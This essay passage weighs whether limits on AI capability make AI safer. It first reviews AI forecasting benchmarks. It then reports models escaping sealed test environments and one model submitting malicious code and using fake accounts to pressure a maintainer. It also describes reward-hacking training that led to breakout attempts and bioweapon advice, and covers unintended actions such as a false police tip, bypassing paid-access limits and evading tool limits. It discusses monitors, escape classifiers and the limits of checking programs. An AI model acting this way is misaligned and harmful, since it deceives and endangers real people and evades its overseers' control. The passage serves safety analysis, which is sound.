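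The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best language models 0.017 points behind superforecasters and projected that they would catch up in November 2026. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

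The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets AI systems that keep improving against a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

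The results on market questions are also less impressive than they look, because entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Market prices may already reflect most of what anyone can know about these events, or forecasters may still have room to improve.

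Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoid the problem of an old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots did against ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
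| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026. They took six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

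AI forecasters' main strength seems to be speed. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville works with the company that built that system, so he has an interest in its success. He also notes that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and misapply probability, as people do.

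AI has caught up with skilled forecasters, but these results do not show that it has moved far beyond them. The bots would level off at about the same score if the best people were already near the limit of what anyone can predict, but they should soon pull ahead if better predictions are possible. Two seasons with close scores are too few to show which is the case.

The tournaments also provide little evidence about planning over many years. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after only 50 days, so its first scores come from questions that resolve quickly. Barak and Edelman would expect AI's advantage to be greatest over fairly short periods and much smaller over a decade. Testing that would require people and machines to forecast the same questions at the same time, using questions that stay open for years.

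## Whether limits on capability make AI safer

Several of the authors who argue for a ceiling on machine intelligence also find it reassuring. Bennett expects AGI to be safer because it will be more limited, and Barak and Edelman think an unpredictable world will keep AI planners from getting far ahead of people. The general inference has three steps:

1. A more intelligent system can gain more control over the world.
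2. A system with more control can do more harm.
3. A ceiling on intelligence is therefore a ceiling on harm.

This argument is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on what a machine is trying to do. Nobody can yet guarantee that an advanced AI will have good goals, but a machine that can't break into a bank's computers won't do so, whatever its goals. People have power over chimpanzees, which are physically stronger, largely because people are more intelligent. If no machine could be much more intelligent than people, none could gain that kind of power over people.

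### Limiting machines on purpose

If no theorem limits AGI enough to make it safe, developers could limit it themselves. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes keeping an AGI no more capable than an average person. "Artificial stupidity" is the paper's term for limits that developers add so that a machine does no better than a human at some task. Video game designers already do this when they make an enemy miss its first shot to give the player time to react.

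An AGI would not have human limits by default, because the hardware to exceed them is cheap. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the brain's storage at no more than 10¹⁵ bits, which would have cost about $6,000 at the 2017 price they quote for hard drives. (They say $50,000, apparently because they treated bits as bytes.) They recommend much tighter limits:

| What to limit | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Long-term storage | About 10 million bits, and never more than 10 gigabytes, since the text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12 |
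| Working memory | Two or three items at a time |
| Speed of decisions | Slower when there are more options, as in people |
| Changes to itself | None, with encrypted code to make them harder |
| Judgement | Human biases that might make it safer |

They list 14 useful biases. The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long things take, would make the AGI bad at planning a takeover. Functional fixedness would stop it from finding malicious new uses for objects. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave much the same with or without supervision.

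People have all these biases, but some people still plan coups and commit fraud. A bias can also work against safety. Conservatism would help an AGI keep its original values, but that is only good if those values were good. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that biases can cause irrational behaviour and call for caution in using them.

They also admit that restricting hardware is not enough. Evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think, so a machine that performed no more operations than a brain could still be more intelligent. It might also rent more computing power online. They argue that the machine could not talk people into removing its limits because it would have only human powers of persuasion, but people with ordinary powers of persuasion often talk others into breaking rules.

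Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that the limits might also prevent general intelligence altogether. GPT-3 is far from an AGI, yet its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 35 times the proposed maximum. The two researchers assume in their design that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks, and they say the design cannot be extended to a safe superintelligence.

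A proved limit, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, needs no enforcement, and no company can gain an advantage by ignoring it, but developers can't adjust it to make AI safer. They can set a limit of their own, such as a cap on storage, well below the level they think is dangerous. However, that cap binds only the developers who adopt it, and a rival can build a more capable machine without it.

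Chosen limits can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment. Limiting each machine also does not limit a group of them. Trazzi and Yampolskiy mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds, but their proposals restrict only individual machines.

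### Where the ceiling would have to be

A limit on capability reduces danger only if it is below the level needed to cause serious harm. That level depends on the harm. Writing a convincing scam email takes little ability, damaging a power grid takes more, and overpowering every government would take far more. A limit between the last two levels would rule out a takeover but not damage to the power grid.

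AI systems well below any proposed ceiling have already acted harmfully. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic adds to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

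AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Such an attack can spread to everyone who later installs the software. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

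Anthropic had already suggested motivated reasoning as one cause of that summer's incidents. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and may have interpreted later evidence to fit that belief. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that confirmation bias would help an AGI keep believing that it should help people, but in these incidents a similar bias may have helped convince a model that its victims were still not real.

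Anthropic also took one of its models and trained it further on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, it then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It also tried to satisfy an automated grader by giving advice on building biological weapons. The original model did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity tests. Since both versions came from the same model, the difference is probably due to what the extra training rewarded rather than to greater intelligence.

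Ability still matters, because a model that could not write working code could not have attempted the attack on the software project. But a limit low enough to prevent the attempt would have to be below what models could already do in July 2026, so no theorem can prove that such a limit exists.

A defender of the inference can reply that these incidents did little damage and that the important question is whether AI could take control from humanity. A ceiling might still lie between today's models and the level of capability needed for a takeover. But none of the proposed bounds specifies either level, and the level needed for a takeover varies with how many copies of a system are running, what equipment they control and how well people defend themselves.

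### Harm through error

A system that generalises poorly can be dangerous because it makes mistakes. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
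- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, and less serious than that of the incidents it had reported over the summer.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was given the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). On a police website about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). This did not require great intelligence, and a more capable model might have realised that the form would reach real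 detectives.

In another case, a research model was supposed to fill in a mock government form. According to *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, the mock form failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. The model then found the real form on a government website and submitted that instead.

A system that handles five million cases a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes 500 mistakes a day, and making it less capable could raise that number. A limit on capability may therefore reduce the danger from a machine that plans to do harm but increase the danger from one with good goals. Which effect is larger depends on the system and its job. For example, it would be a bad idea to deliberately add the planning fallacy to an AI that schedules hospital operations.

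### Rice's theorem

Formal limits also apply to the people and programs that check AI systems. Many properties of programs are undecidable, including whether they halt. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine whether every given program has it. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the theorem as a generalisation of the halting problem.

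Suppose a checker could read any program and determine whether it would ever send a command to erase a hospital's records. Someone could then use the checker to find out whether any program *p* halts on a given input:

1. Write a new program that runs *p* on that input in isolation, so that nothing *p* does can reach the hospital.
2. Add an instruction to send the erase command as soon as *p* finishes.
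3. Give the text of the new program to the checker, without running it.

The new program sends the command if *p* halts and never sends it if *p* runs for ever. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether *p* halts. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The general proof replaces the erase command with any program *D* that has the property in question. The new program runs *p* and then runs *D* on whatever input it was given, so it does exactly what *D* does if *p* halts and never produces any output otherwise. If a program that never produces output also has the property, the proof uses a *D* that lacks it, and a "yes" from the checker then means that *p* never halts.

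No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a given harmful thing. The same limit would apply to a superintelligent checker that followed an algorithm, and to an AI checking whether its successor was safe.

Rice's theorem is worse for defenders than for attackers. A defender who wants to approve every harmless program and reject every harmful one needs a universal method, which the theorem rules out, while an attacker only has to find one flaw in one program. A limit on what algorithms can do may therefore make AI more dangerous, because it makes checking harder without necessarily making attacks harder.

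Another theorem in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, the law of requisite variety, limits anyone who tries to control a system. Roughly, a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances that require different treatment. If each of 100 faults needs its own remedy and a supervisor has only ten remedies, at least 90 faults will go uncorrected. Switching the system off may deal with all 100, but only if the supervisor notices the fault and can still reach the switch.

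### Programs that people can check

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. But Rice's theorem, like the halting problem, only rules out a single method that works for every program. People can still prove that some programs are safe in a particular respect, and reviewers can reject programs that lack such a proof.

Developers can design programs to be easy to check. If a program takes only 20 yes-or-no inputs and always stops within a fixed time, a computer can test it on all of the roughly one million possible inputs. A more complicated program can come with a proof that it never sends a particular harmful command, and a checker can reject every program that lacks such a proof. The checker will reject some programs that would never send the command, but if the proofs are valid and their assumptions hold, it will never approve one that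 would.

Another approach is to put a filter between the program and the outside world. If every command has to pass through a filter that removes the erase command, the hospital's records are safe from that command whatever the program does. The checker only has to examine the filter and confirm that the program can't bypass it, even if the program is too complicated for anyone to understand.

Anthropic now uses a less certain version of this in its tests. A classifier sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones to detect attempts to escape from the test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can miss an attempt, but Rice's theorem does not rule out this method, because the classifier checks each action as it comes and does not have to predict everything the model will ever do.

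Undecidability is often not the main difficulty with neural networks. A single pass through a language model always ends, because the number of layers is fixed. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. That is too many to test, and nobody understands the model's weights well enough to prove much about how it will respond.

Harm can also be hard to define. A filter can recognise an erase command by its text, but not a false tip to the police. The same words would be useful if true, so the filter would need facts about the case that are not in the program.

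### What animals suggest about control

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, thinks people should judge AGI by the only general intelligence that already exists, that of animals and especially humans. Like Bennett and like Roli and colleagues, he stresses that an organism's abilities depend on its body and surroundings. But he does not conclude that machines will be limited, and he expects that an AGI could out-think people, copy its mind and keep learning over a much longer life than a human's.

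He recommends modest expectations for alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human values. No amount of training makes a dog or a person behave perfectly, and he thinks the same will be true of an AGI. The best people can hope for is "bounded alignment", meaning that an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

His main argument is that usefulness and obedience conflict. Even a robot waiter would have to act without constant guidance, deal with unexpected situations and set its own intermediate goals. An agent creative and independent enough to do this well could also deceive or disobey. Because it would keep learning, it might also lose whatever good behaviour it had when it left the factory.

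This shows that a capable agent could behave badly, but not how often it would. Good accountants know how to commit fraud, for example, but most don't commit it. Minai also thinks a generally intelligent agent needs drives of its own, starting with self-preservation. Animals evolved such drives because those without them died. Developers select AI systems for other things, so a machine might do most cognitive tasks well without such drives.

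Agents that behave acceptably "almost always" may also not be safe enough. Minai expects millions or billions of independent agents. If a million agents each took 100 actions a day and 99.99% of those actions were acceptable, 10,000 actions a day would still be unacceptable. A software agent can also reach any computer connected to the internet, whereas a badly behaved dog can bite only the people near it.

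Minai's proposals follow from the comparison with animals. He would teach an AGI values in stages from the start, as parents do with children, instead of correcting a powerful model after it has learned from vast data. He would also make AGI more like a biological brain, so people and machines could understand each other better. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want a human-like machine partly because it would be weaker, whereas Minai wants one because it would be less alien. He accepts that even this might fail under stress, as it does in people.

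### The pace of human change

Another view is that society will limit the effects of AI even if nothing limits its intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capability.

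An AI might take only an afternoon to design a better way to run a hospital, but the hospital would still have to retrain its staff, replace its equipment and satisfy regulators, which could take years. The prediction that such delays will slow AI's effects does not require any limit on intelligence, so evidence that machines are becoming more capable does not refute it.

Slow adoption could make AI safer by giving people time to find problems before they depend on a system. Kapoor and colleagues also want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

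The false murder tip is a small example of resilience, because the police's usual filtering of unreliable tips protected them from a machine's mistake. 杨 reports that the police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate, although Anthropic did not tell them where it had come from until October.

Slow adoption protects less against harm that does not depend on adoption. The model began its attack on the software project during a test, and no organisation had to change how it worked for that to happen. If the maintainer had accepted the code, automatic updates could have delivered it to users within hours.
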